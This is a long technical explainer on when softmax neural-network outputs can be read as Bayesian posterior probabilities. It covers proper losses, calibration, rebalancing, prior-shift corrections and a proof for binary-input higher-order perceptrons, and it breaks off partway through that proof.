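# When a softmax network's outputs can be read as Bayesian posterior probabilities, and how the coding of its inputs matters

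## What it means to read a network's outputs as posterior probabilities

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, based on data such as biopsy measurements or the pixels of a photograph. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. Training tunes these weights on examples whose class is already known. The network usually returns one positive number per class, and these numbers sum to one. People naturally read them as probabilities, so they take 0.77 beside "malignant" to mean a 77% chance of cancer.

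A network's outputs can sometimes be read as posterior probabilities, but sometimes they are only scores between zero and one. The difference may not matter to someone who just wants the most likely class, but it matters in many practical uses. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, give the example of a machine that reads dollar amounts on cheques. A wrong amount costs more than a human's time, so the machine should pass a cheque to a human whenever no class is probable enough. That rule works only if the outputs are posterior probabilities.

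### Class scores, softmax and Bayes' rule

Before it produces anything like a probability, the network computes a class score for each class. In the simplest design the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, uses a tiny image of four pixels that shows a cat, a chicken or a dog, and supposes that the scores come out as 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. These can't be probabilities. They sum to 3.5, and with other weights some of them could be negative. The softmax function repairs both faults by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

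$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the score for class j and $\hat{y}_j$ is the output. The three exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives outputs of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the outputs unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Each difference is the log-odds of two classes, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The score for chicken is 1.2 higher than the score for cat, and e to the power 1.2 is about 3.3, so the output for chicken is about 3.3 times the output for cat.

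The training examples have one-hot labels, which are lists with a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. If the classes are cat, chicken and dog, the label for a chicken is (0, 1, 0). Numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 instead would put the chicken at a meaningless halfway point between the cat and the dog. One-hot labels contain no intermediate probabilities, so if a trained network returns 0.69, that number has to come from many similar images whose labels disagree.

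What should the number be? Bayes' rule supplies the standard. Take a clinic where 30% of the breast tumours examined are malignant, and where the laboratory records one yes-or-no finding: whether the cell nuclei have ragged outlines. Suppose 80% of malignant tumours have them and 10% of benign ones do. (These are made-up figures.) The 30% is the prior, the probability of the class before anyone looks at the slide. The 80% and the 10% are likelihoods, the probability of the finding given each class. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the class given the finding:

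$$P(\text{class} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{class})\,P(\text{class})}{P(x)}$$

For a ragged tumour, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for malignant and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for benign. The denominator is their sum, 0.31, so the posterior probability of malignancy is 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77. For a smooth tumour, the same calculation gives 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09.

A posterior probability depends on the population and on how each case is described. The 0.77 is the proportion of tumours with ragged outlines at this clinic that are malignant, although any particular tumour either is malignant or isn't. At a screening centre where 2% of tumours are malignant, a ragged outline would give a posterior of 0.14. Adding a second measurement to the description would change the probability again.

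As Cowsik and Clark (2019) point out in *Breast Cancer Diagnosis by Higher-Order Probabilistic Perceptrons*, softmax is Bayes' rule if each class score equals the log of the likelihood plus the log of the prior. In the clinic example, those scores are −1.43 for malignant and −2.66 for benign. Exponentiating them gives 0.24 and 0.07, and normalising gives a 0.77 probability of malignancy. Any pair of scores gives the same probability if the malignant score is 1.23 higher. This holds for every kind of input, but a given network may not be able to compute the right score differences from x, and training may not find the weights that do.

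### Three readings of the same number

"The network gives Bayesian probabilities" can mean at least three different things, and people slide between them.

Reading a network's outputs as posterior probabilities can mean that the output equals P(class | x) for every input x. This demanding standard is called the posterior reading here. At the clinic, it requires the network to output 0.77 for every ragged tumour and 0.09 for every smooth one. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, an early paper on softmax, Bridle takes P(class | x) as the desired output of a classifier.

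It can also mean that the output is calibrated. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a paper on predicting when drivers will change lanes, gives the usual definition: about 80% of the cases that receive a probability of 80% for a class should belong to that class. Calibration compares the stated probability with the observed frequency across all cases that share an output, so it does not constrain the output for any single input.

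If a network's output is P(class | x) for every x, then the network is calibrated, so about 77% of the cases with an output of 0.77 will be malignant. But a calibrated network's outputs are not necessarily posterior probabilities given x. If 30% of patients have malignant tumours, a network that ignores the slide and returns 0.3 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't give the probability of malignancy given each patient's slide.

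*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a less extreme case. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, and 60% of them have cancer. Yet the group may contain one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If the subgroups are the same size, the errors cancel and the classifier passes the calibration check. The paper distinguishes three quantities: the true posterior, the classifier's score, and the average true posterior among all cases with that score. A classifier is calibrated when the score equals this average. The grouping loss is the part of the prediction error that comes from true posteriors varying around the average.

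Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that this confusion is common in the literature, partly because plain-English definitions of calibration often describe the posterior reading instead. Recent work still uses the word both ways. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) defines a "complete" form of calibration as equality between the output and p(y | x), which is the posterior reading. So it's worth checking how a paper defines "calibrated" before relying on the term.

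The remaining sense of "Bayesian" concerns the weights. Ordinary training produces a point estimate, a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead puts a probability distribution on the weights, as Huber (2020) explains in *Bayesian Perceptron*. Training turns a prior over the weights into a posterior, and a prediction averages the outputs of all the weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that classifiers should compute their outputs this way, and observed that averaging "moderates" the outputs of the single most probable network.

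Huber's approximation for a two-class network illustrates the size of the effect. With no uncertainty about the weights, a score difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If uncertainty about the weights gives that score difference a variance of 4, the averaged probability falls to about 0.78. As the variance grows without limit, the probability approaches one half.

Weight averaging gives the probability one should assign to a tumour's class, given a limited training set and prior beliefs about the weights. P(class | x) is a property of the population and doesn't depend on any network. A network with one fixed set of weights can match it exactly, and an averaged output can miss it if the data are few or no weight setting comes close. An ordinary softmax network therefore isn't Bayesian in the weight-averaging sense, but that is no objection to reading its outputs as posterior probabilities.

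### Why summing to one is no evidence

The outputs of a softmax network sum to one because the function exponentiates its inputs and divides each result by their total. Bridle introduced it to turn "unconstrained values" into positive numbers that sum to one. Even an untrained network with random weights produces such outputs, so these properties don't show that the outputs are posterior probabilities.

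Multiplying the cat, chicken and dog scores by four before applying softmax raises the output for chicken from 0.69 to 0.99, and dividing them by four lowers it to 0.42. The ranking stays the same and each version is a valid probability distribution, but at most one of the three can be the posterior. Qin and Kim (2019), in *Softmax Is Not an Artificial Trick*, treat softmax outputs as a distribution over the classes because they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. This is correct, but it doesn't establish that the distribution is the posterior.

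In older networks, the sum of the outputs was informative. Richard and Lippmann trained three kinds of network with a squared-error loss on artificial problems where they knew the true posteriors. Nothing in the training forced the outputs to sum to one, but the sums were close to one wherever training data were plentiful. Where data were sparse, the sums drifted away from one in two of the three kinds, so Richard and Lippmann proposed treating a departure from one as a sign of poor probability estimates. This check can't be used on a softmax network, because its outputs always sum to one. Their companion check, which compares the average output for each class with how often the class occurs, can still expose a bad softmax network, but some bad networks pass it, including the one that returns 0.3 for every patient.

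### The claim about binary inputs

Cowsik and Clark worked with a softmax network called the higher-order probabilistic perceptron (HOPP), which Clark and other co-workers had developed earlier. It has no hidden layer. Each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of distinct inputs. When every input is either 0 or 1 and the network can use products of every size, some setting of the weights provably makes the outputs match Bayes' rule exactly.

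Cowsik and Clark used the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which includes measurements such as the radius and area of cell nuclei from 569 patients. These inputs are continuous, and the proof doesn't cover continuous inputs. They wrote that one must expect the interpretation of the output as the ideal Bayesian posterior to be "degraded by the deviation from binary input coding" here.

Cowsik and Clark expected harm from moving away from binary coding, the favourable case for which there is a proof. The claim is often reversed, and omitting the words "the deviation from" is enough to make the sentence blame binary coding instead. A practitioner who believed the reversed version might replace 0/1 inputs with finer measurements to rescue the Bayesian reading, and so leave the only case the proof covers. After recoding the measurements as bits in later experiments, Cowsik and Clark described the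 resulting models as having both the architecture and the input coding that rigorous Bayesian inference requires, which leaves no doubt about what they meant. "Binary" here refers to the inputs, not to the one-hot labels, which consist of zeros and ones in any case, or to the number of classes.

Even when stated correctly, the claim is only an expectation, with no theorem to support it and no estimate of how large the degradation should be. A proof that covers only binary inputs doesn't show that the posterior reading fails for other inputs, and Richard and Lippmann's own analysis allows both kinds. The claim is also in some tension with the rest of its sentence, where Cowsik and Clark call the network general enough to represent any input-output function of practical interest to arbitrary precision. The true posterior is such a function, so if the network can represent it, the expected degradation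 must come from something other than a limit on what the network can represent.

Even with binary inputs, a network's outputs may not be the true posterior probabilities, because the proof shows that suitable weights exist but training may not find them. Richard and Lippmann say that good estimates depend on enough training data, a complex enough network, and classes sampled in their true proportions. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) makes the complexity condition precise by requiring the true posterior to be one of the functions that the architecture can produce. If that condition holds and the loss is suitable, the outputs are exact once training has fully converged.

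It makes sense to begin with what one can settle on paper and leave until last what needs held-out data, meaning cases kept out of training:

1. Does the training loss reach its lowest expected value at the true probabilities, and do the labels and class frequencies in the sample match the population of interest?
2. Can the network's class scores reproduce the true log-odds for some setting of the weights?
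3. Are the inputs binary, and if not, does the form of the class scores still suit them?
4. Is there enough training data to pin the weights down?
5. On held-out cases, do the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies?
6. Among held-out cases with the same output, do some subgroups belong to the class much more often than others?

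## Checking the loss, the labels and the training sample

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The loss therefore determines what the outputs would be if training went perfectly. With squared error or cross-entropy, the two losses that most classifiers use, they would be the posterior probabilities. Richard and Lippmann published a short proof for each loss.

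### Squared error

Let $y_i$ be the output for class i at an input x, and let $d_i$ be the matching entry of the one-hot label. The squared-error loss is the sum of $(y_i - d_i)^2$ over the classes. The outputs depend only on x, so cases with the same x get the same outputs even when their labels differ. The best outputs at x minimize the average loss over these cases.

Let $m_i$ be the average of $d_i$ over the cases with input x. Writing $y_i - d_i$ as $(y_i - m_i) + (m_i - d_i)$ and squaring gives

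$$(y_i-d_i)^2=(y_i-m_i)^2+2(y_i-m_i)(m_i-d_i)+(m_i-d_i)^2$$

Now average over the cases with input x. The middle term disappears because $m_i - d_i$ averages zero, which leaves

$$E[(y_i-d_i)^2\mid x]=(y_i-m_i)^2+\mathrm{var}(d_i\mid x)$$

The variance measures how much the labels at x disagree. It doesn't contain $y_i$, so changing the weights doesn't affect it. The other term is zero when $y_i = m_i$. Since $d_i$ is 1 for cases in class i and 0 for the rest, its average at x, $m_i$, is the proportion of cases there that belong to class i, which is P(class i | x).

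At the clinic in the earlier example, 77% of tumours with ragged outlines are malignant. If the network gives all of them 0.77, the average squared error on that output is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177, all of which is variance in the labels. An output of 0.90 raises the average to 0.194. No network can get below 0.177 on these tumours, because some are malignant and others benign despite having the same ragged outline. Richard and Lippmann used this point to dispute a rule of thumb of their day, that a network needs more training if its outputs are far from 0 and 1, because such outputs may only mean that the classes overlap.

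### Cross-entropy

Softmax networks usually train on cross-entropy, which charges each case minus the logarithm of the output for its true class. Write $P_i$ for P(class i | x). A fraction $P_i$ of the cases at x belong to class i, so the average loss there is

$$-\sum_i P_i\log y_i \;=\; -\sum_i P_i\log P_i \;+\; \sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{y_i}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true probabilities. Like the variance, it is a cost that the network cannot change. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outputs are from the true probabilities. It is never negative, because log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t. Putting $t = y_i/P_i$ into that inequality gives

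$$\sum_i P_i\log\frac{y_i}{P_i}\;\le\;\sum_i (y_i-P_i)\;=\;0$$

The two sides are equal only when every $y_i$ equals $P_i$, so again the posterior is the only minimum. The last step requires the outputs to sum to one, because without that constraint a network could lower this loss by raising all its outputs at once.

For ragged tumours the entropy is about 0.54, and an output of 0.90 costs 0.61 on average.

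Richard and Lippmann's cross-entropy proof is for a slightly different loss, which suits networks whose outputs need not sum to one. The loss is computed separately for each output, and its average is $-P_i\log y_i-(1-P_i)\log(1-y_i)$. The slope of this average is $(y_i-P_i)/(y_i(1-y_i))$, which is negative below $P_i$ and positive above it, so the average loss is lowest at $y_i = P_i$. They called the softmax version "normalized likelihood" and justified it as choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

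### The proofs do not depend on the input coding

Both proofs hold x fixed and use only the labels of the cases that share it. They don't depend on any property of x, so x could be a row of bits, a list of cell measurements or a photograph. Richard and Lippmann ran all their simulations with a single continuous input.

Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, came closest to setting a condition on the inputs. Their proof counts cases, so it divides the input space into a finite number of regions and treats each class's probability density as constant within a region. Binary inputs meet this condition automatically, since n of them have only $2^n$ combinations. Continuous inputs can break it, but the paper's example, two classes whose boundary is a fractal coastline, is exotic. Richard and Lippmann's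 argument doesn't count cases by region, so it doesn't need the condition. The loss therefore isn't the reason if departing from binary coding does weaken the reading of outputs as posteriors, as Cowsik and Clark expected.

Several groups reached the squared-error result at about the same time. Richard and Lippmann traced the two-class case to Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook and listed seven derivations from 1989 to 1991, including papers by White, Gish, and Bourlard and Wellekens. In *Least-Squares Learning and Approximation of Posterior Probabilities on Classification Problems*, Shoemaker, Carlin and colleagues (1991) split the expected error in the same way, into a constant and a weighted squared distance from the posterior. In *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993) worked out exactly which losses have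 the posterior as the minimizer of their expected value.

### What the proofs need

The proofs describe an ideal, and they reach the posterior only under these conditions:

1. The loss is proper: its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. (A strictly proper loss has no other minimum.)
2. Training reaches that minimum.
3. Some setting of the weights produces the posterior at every x.
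4. The training data are unlimited, so that averages over the sample equal averages over the population.
5. The training cases are a random sample of the population in which the network will work.

Good accuracy doesn't show that a loss is proper. Replacing the square in squared error with a fourth power changes the output for the ragged tumours from 0.77 to 0.60, according to Hampshire and Pearlmutter's formula for such losses. In general, if the error is raised to the power R, the odds given by the output are the (R − 1)th root of the true odds of the class, P/(1 − P). Powers above 2 pull the outputs towards one half, and powers below 2 push them towards 0 or 1. The most probable class still gets the highest output, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the distortion.

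Failing to meet the third condition does less harm. Miller and colleagues proved that a network too simple to express the posterior still comes as close to it as it can, as measured by the loss, provided that the loss is proper and training finds the minimum. They illustrate this with six data points that share three input values. A parabola can pass through the average label at each value, and although a straight line can't, the line that best fits the six points also best fits the three averages.

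Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a network's outputs fit the posterior. Shoemaker and colleagues found that networks with two hidden units could come within 0.1% of the best possible accuracy, 77.9%, on a three-class problem, yet they fitted the posterior less well than slightly larger networks.

The second and fourth conditions never hold exactly. Training often settles in a local optimum, and developers of language models then train the model further on other objectives. The first and fifth conditions are easier to check because they depend on recorded decisions.

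### Training choices that change what the outputs mean

With several routine choices, a network's outputs are no longer posterior probabilities. The table gives the outputs for malignancy that a perfectly trained network would produce at the clinic under each choice.

| Training choice | Ragged outline (posterior 0.77) | Smooth outline (posterior 0.09) | Way back to the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
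| Squared error or cross-entropy | 0.77 | 0.09 | None needed |
| Fourth-power error | 0.60 | 0.31 | Cube the odds |
| Class weights that balance the classes | 0.89 | 0.18 | Divide by the weights, then renormalise |
| Keeping all errors but only a quarter of other cases | 0.46 | 0.28 | None without the selection rates |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | Subtract 0.05, then divide by 0.9 |
| Focal loss with γ = 2 | 0.61 | 0.29 | A fixed formula |

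**Class weights and resampling.** When one class is rare, developers often multiply the loss on its cases by a larger weight. If class i has weight $w_i$, the average cross-entropy at x becomes $-\sum_i w_iP_i\log y_i$. The products $w_iP_i$ no longer sum to one, but dividing them by their total gives a new set of probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{w_iP_i}{\sum_k w_kP_k}$$

The average loss is then a positive constant times $-\sum_i q_i\log y_i$. This is ordinary cross-entropy with $q$ in place of $P$, so by the earlier proof its minimum is at $y_i = q_i$. At the clinic, balancing the classes gives malignant cases a weight of 1/0.3 and benign cases a weight of 1/0.7. For a ragged tumour, the weighted terms are 0.24/0.3 = 0.8 for malignant and 0.07/0.7 = 0.1 for benign, so the malignant output is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

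Copying malignant cases until the classes are equal, or discarding benign cases at random, has the same effect. All three methods raise the log-odds of malignancy by the same amount at every x, here by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Comparing the average output with the class frequency reveals the problem, since the balanced network's average output is 0.40 at a clinic where 30% of tumours are malignant.

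One reason to rebalance the sample is that missing a cancer does more harm than a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to change the proportion of negative examples so that a two-class classifier takes this difference in harm into account. But one can instead leave the sample alone and lower the threshold for calling a tumour malignant, so the outputs are still posterior probabilities.

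*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the evidence on SMOTE, a popular method that creates new cases of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. In a 2022 study of logistic regression that it describes, undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class. Moving the threshold improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms just as much as these methods did. A 2024 project built 1,566 prediction models on four health databases and found that random over- and undersampling also led to overestimated risks. None of the 71 empirical studies collected in the review reported a measure of calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-ran published clinical prediction tasks, advises against routine rebalancing when the aim is a well-calibrated risk.

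In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested two kinds of tree ensemble, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees, on five public datasets. Random undersampling raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, from 0.052 to 0.186. Oversampling raised it only to 0.064 and class weights only to 0.058, although the derivation above predicts the same shift for all three. Oversampling and class weights probably had less effect because flexible trees fit many training cases almost perfectly, and giving those cases more weight changes little. Liu's recommendation of class weights for calibrated probabilities therefore shouldn't reassure anyone whose network does reach the minimum of a weighted loss.

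On Liu's most imbalanced dataset, with 70 common cases for every rare one, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the small training set that undersampling leaves, because a subsample of about 50 cases did equally badly. But that subsample was also balanced, so the comparison can't show whether the small sample or the altered class frequencies raised the error.

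**Hard cases.** Richard and Lippmann warned against filling the training set with cases that the network often confuses. In the clinic example, a classifier might call every ragged tumour malignant and every smooth one benign, then be retrained on all of its errors but only a quarter of the cases it got right. Its errors among ragged tumours are the benign ones, so the proportion of malignant cases in that group falls from 0.77 to 0.46. Among smooth tumours the proportion rises from 0.09 to 0.28, because the errors there are the malignant ones. The log-odds of malignancy therefore fall for ragged tumours and rise for smooth ones, and no single correction per class can undo both changes.

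Choosing cases by their input alone is safer. If a clinic collects extra slides of ragged tumours, whatever the diagnosis, the proportion of malignant cases at each x does not change.

**Label smoothing.** This technique softens the one-hot label to discourage extreme outputs. With K classes and a smoothing strength ε, the entry for the true class becomes 1 − ε + ε/K and every other entry becomes ε/K. Squared error and cross-entropy still lead to the average label, since Miller and colleagues' result covers any target between 0 and 1. At a given x, a fraction $P_i$ of the labels have the higher value and the rest have the lower one, so the average is

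$$y_i=P_i\left(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right)+(1-P_i)\frac{\varepsilon}{K}=(1-\varepsilon)P_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With two classes and ε = 0.1, the ideal output is 0.95 when the diagnosis is certain and 0.75 for the ragged tumours. Inverting the formula recovers the posterior if the network learned the average label accurately.

**Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy of each case by $(1-y)^\gamma$, where y is the output for the true class, so cases where y is already near 1 add little to the loss. It is common in object detection and problems with rare classes. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved that minimizing focal loss ranks the classes correctly, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero.

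At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another can't change the average loss. This means that $P_i\,\varphi(y_i)/y_i$ must be the same for every class, where

$$\varphi(y)=(1-y)^\gamma-\gamma(1-y)^{\gamma-1}y\log y$$

So $P_i$ is proportional to $y_i/\varphi(y_i)$, and normalising these values over the classes gives the posterior. With two classes and γ = 2, a posterior of 0.90 produces an output of about 0.69. Any output strictly between one half and 1 understates the true probability. With many classes, small outputs can overstate it.

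The formula worked almost perfectly in an artificial three-class problem with known posterior probabilities. On real photographs, it improved the calibration of conventionally trained networks for house numbers but worsened it for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suspected that the CIFAR-10 networks had overfitted and never reached the minimum that the formula assumes. In line with this, the formula helped less as they shrank the training set or enlarged the network. Some losses have no such formula, including the hinge loss of support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The hinge loss can lead to the right class, but the resulting scores don't contain enough information to recover the posterior.

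### The list of classes must be complete

Softmax outputs also depend on the list of classes. They sum to one over that list, so they can only estimate P(class | x, and the case belongs to a listed class). If a fifth of the clinic's ragged lumps were a third condition that never appeared in training, the network would still output 0.77 for malignancy, but the true proportion would be 0.62.

*Latent Cognizance* (Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul, 2021) tested this with artificial data from four classes, leaving one class out of training. When the missing class made up 94% of the population, the outputs had a mean squared error of 0.19 against the full posterior, but only 0.0008 against the posterior restricted to the three classes used in training. When it made up 10%, the two errors were 0.0044 and 0.0017. A few cases from a missing class therefore do little harm, but a large output is not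 evidence that a case belongs to any of the classes used in training.

### Correcting for different class frequencies

Developers often can't train on a random sample of the population. For example, because cancers are rare, a hospital may train a network on equal numbers of malignant and benign slides and then use it for screening. If only the class frequencies change, and the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the difference is a prior shift and has an exact correction.

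In Bayes' rule, the class frequency is simply a multiplier, the prior. Richard and Lippmann therefore divide each output by the class's frequency in training and multiply by its frequency in use. Normalising the results gives

$$P_{\text{use}}(i\mid x)=\frac{y_i\,\pi_i^{\text{use}}/\pi_i^{\text{train}}}{\sum_k y_k\,\pi_k^{\text{use}}/\pi_k^{\text{train}}}$$

where π stands for a class frequency. Suppose the network trained on half malignant and half benign slides, and it outputs 0.90 for a patient in a population where 1% have cancer. The malignant term is 0.90 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 and the benign term is 0.10 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198. The corrected probability is 0.018/0.216, or about 0.083. An apparently near-certain cancer is really a one-in-twelve chance.

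In a softmax network, the correction adds the logarithm of $\pi_i^{\text{use}}/\pi_i^{\text{train}}$ to each class score and requires no retraining. The new class frequencies can come from records that contain no inputs, such as health statistics. The same arithmetic reverses the effect of class weights if the network has reached the minimum of the weighted loss.

Richard and Lippmann reported that in speech recognition, dividing the outputs for word fragments by the fragments' frequencies in the training data, before combining the results into whole words, greatly reduced the number of wrong words.

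The new frequencies are often unknown. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a way to estimate them from unlabelled cases using the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The method starts with the training frequencies as its estimate and corrects the output for every new case. It then takes the average corrected output as the next estimate and repeats until the estimate settles.

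Newer methods try to improve on this. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, reports consistently better estimates than EM on two standard image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses class frequencies that change while the network is in use. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* tracks these changing frequencies using the network's confident predictions.

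### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that malignant tumours look the same in both places, and that benign ones do too. Screening may find cancers earlier, when fewer have ragged outlines. If only 50% of malignant tumours at a screening centre were ragged, compared with 80% at the clinic, then at 2% prevalence the posterior probability that a ragged tumour is malignant would be 0.09. Correcting the clinic's output for prevalence alone gives 0.14.

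SMOTE breaks the same assumption, because its synthetic cases change the distribution of inputs within the rare class. It can also turn inputs of 0 and 1 into fractions. Liu applied the prior correction to gradient-boosted trees trained with SMOTE, and the calibration error did not change significantly (0.090 before, 0.096 after). Recalibration on held-out labelled cases reduced it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the prior correction didn't help because SMOTE had altered the input distribution, but that may not be the whole explanation. If the trees never fully learned the artificial class frequencies, the formula would also have had little to correct.

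The correction also carries over any error in the original outputs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the error stays the same size in log-odds but may grow or shrink in probability. Suppose the right output for the patient above was 0.99 on balanced data and the network gave 0.90, a difference of 0.09. After correction to 1% prevalence, the right output is 0.50 and the network's is 0.083, a difference of about 0.42.

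Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested the label-free EM method on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options the user supplies. Jev had no training frequencies for their tasks, so they used its average prediction on a development set instead. Under simulated prior shift, EM lowered the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, where Jev was initially worst calibrated. EM had no significant effect on three other datasets, and recalibration with labelled data helped far more.

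Iqbal and colleagues explain that EM has no guarantee here because its argument requires the outputs to be the true posterior for the original population, and matching the average prediction doesn't ensure that. The correction also only rescales outputs, so a class with an output of exactly zero stays at zero. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports a related limit on CIFAR-10, where shifting the log-probabilities wasn't enough. They were miscalibrated even without a change in class frequencies, so they also needed rescaling.

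Even knowing the new prevalence exactly doesn't determine which correction to use. Lenders often adjust a model's default probabilities to match a forecast default rate, and *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) points out that more than one adjustment can produce the same rate. The prior correction is right if the records of defaulters and non-defaulters each look as they did before and only the proportions of the two groups have changed. If borrowers with the same records have become more likely to default, a different adjustment is needed. But the lender can't tell from the overall default rate which of the two has happened.

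## Why binary inputs allow an exact match with Bayes' rule

A proper loss makes the true posteriors the target of training, but some setting of the weights must also produce them. With the clinic's single yes-or-no finding, such a setting exists because the network has two adjustable numbers, a constant and a weight, and only two posteriors to match. The input x is 1 for a ragged outline and 0 for a smooth one. The log-odds of malignancy are log(0.24/0.07) = 1.23 for ragged tumours and log(0.06/0.63) = −2.35 for smooth ones. A constant of −2.35 and a weight of 3.58 on x produce both values, and softmax turns them into posteriors of 0.77 and 0.09.

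An exact match is harder with more findings. Thirty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a billion patterns, each with its own posterior, but a weighted sum of thirty inputs plus a constant has only 31 adjustable numbers. The HOPP gets the additional adjustable numbers it needs by adding products of inputs to the sum.

### The network and its origin in nuclear physics

For K inputs, the HOPP's score for class λ is

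$$u_\lambda(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,K\}}w_{\lambda,S}\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

The sum has one term for every set S of distinct inputs. The empty set's product counts as 1, so its weight is the constant term. With three inputs there are eight terms: a constant, the three inputs, the three products of two inputs, and the product of all three. Squares such as $x_1^2$ never appear. The number of inputs in a product is called its interaction order. The network originated in physics, and Cowsik and Clark compare the longer products to the three-body and higher forces that physicists sometimes add to forces between pairs of particles.

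The HOPP came out of attempts to predict the properties of atomic nuclei from data alone. In *Neural networks that learn to predict probabilities*, Gernoth and Clark (1995) modelled the stability and decay of nuclides, which are kinds of nucleus defined by their numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N). According to *Statistical Modeling of Nuclear Systematics*, by Clark, Mavrommatis and colleagues, these networks predicted whether a nuclide is stable and, if not, how often it decays in each possible way, such as alpha decay or fission. The largest gap between a predicted and a true probability for each nuclide averaged less than 5% over the training nuclides and less than 15% over nuclides kept out of training.

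The HOPP appeared in a preprint by Clark, Gernoth and Ristig (1999), *Higher-order probabilistic perceptrons as bayesian inference engines*, and in a 1999 *Physical Review E* paper by the same authors and Dittmar. The preprint's report number, IC-94-236, suggests that the idea dates from about 1994. Gernoth's *Nuclear physics with neural networks* (1999) surveys the decay networks and also HOPPs that classify nuclides as stable or unstable.

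A nucleus has whole numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N), so a binary code can represent them without rounding. The group's early code used sixteen inputs, each 0 or 1, with eight for the binary digits of Z and eight for those of N. Lead-208, with 82 protons and 126 neutrons, becomes 01010010 followed by 01111110. Clark and colleagues credit this code to papers from 1992 and 1993, and do not say how the 1995 networks coded Z and N. Those networks may well have used the same code, since Mavrommatis, Athanassopoulos and colleagues still used it for most of their networks that predict half-lives in *Statistical modeling with neural nets* (1998).

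This code also shows why products of bits matter. Whether Z is even depends only on its last bit, but whether Z is 82 depends on all eight. 82 is one of the "magic" numbers, at which protons fill a shell and nuclei are unusually stable. A score that is higher at 82 and constant everywhere else needs products of up to eight bits.

### The proof

Cowsik and Clark give a short version of the proof in an appendix. It starts from the class scores that turn softmax into Bayes' rule:

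$$u_\lambda(x)=\ln p(x\mid\lambda)+\ln P(\lambda)$$

The log prior doesn't depend on x, so the constant term can include it. We still need to show that the log likelihood is a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs.

The next step splits the likelihood into factors by interaction order:

$$p(x\mid\lambda)=\prod_i\rho_i(x_i\mid\lambda)\prod_{i<j}\rho_{ij}(x_i,x_j\mid\lambda)\cdots\rho_{1\dots K}(x_1,\dots,x_K\mid\lambda)$$

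The single-input factors alone describe inputs that are independent within the class. The pair factors correct for inputs that tend to occur together or exclude each other, and the later factors correct for patterns among three or more inputs that the pairs don't explain. If no probability is zero, this factorization is always possible, because the last factor depends on all K inputs and can correct any remaining difference.

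Now take one pair factor. Two bits have four patterns, so the factor has only four values, $\rho_{00}$, $\rho_{01}$, $\rho_{10}$ and $\rho_{11}$. A single expression covers all four:

$$\rho(x_1,x_2)=\rho_{11}^{\,x_1x_2}\;\rho_{10}^{\,x_1(1-x_2)}\;\rho_{01}^{\,(1-x_1)x_2}\;\rho_{00}^{\,(1-x_1)(1-x_2)}$$

For the pattern 10, the second exponent is 1 and the other three are 0, so the right-hand side is $\rho_{10}$. The other patterns work the same way. This step requires binary inputs. If both inputs were 0.5, every exponent would be one quarter and the expression would give the geometric mean of the four values, which may be unrelated to the likelihood at that point.

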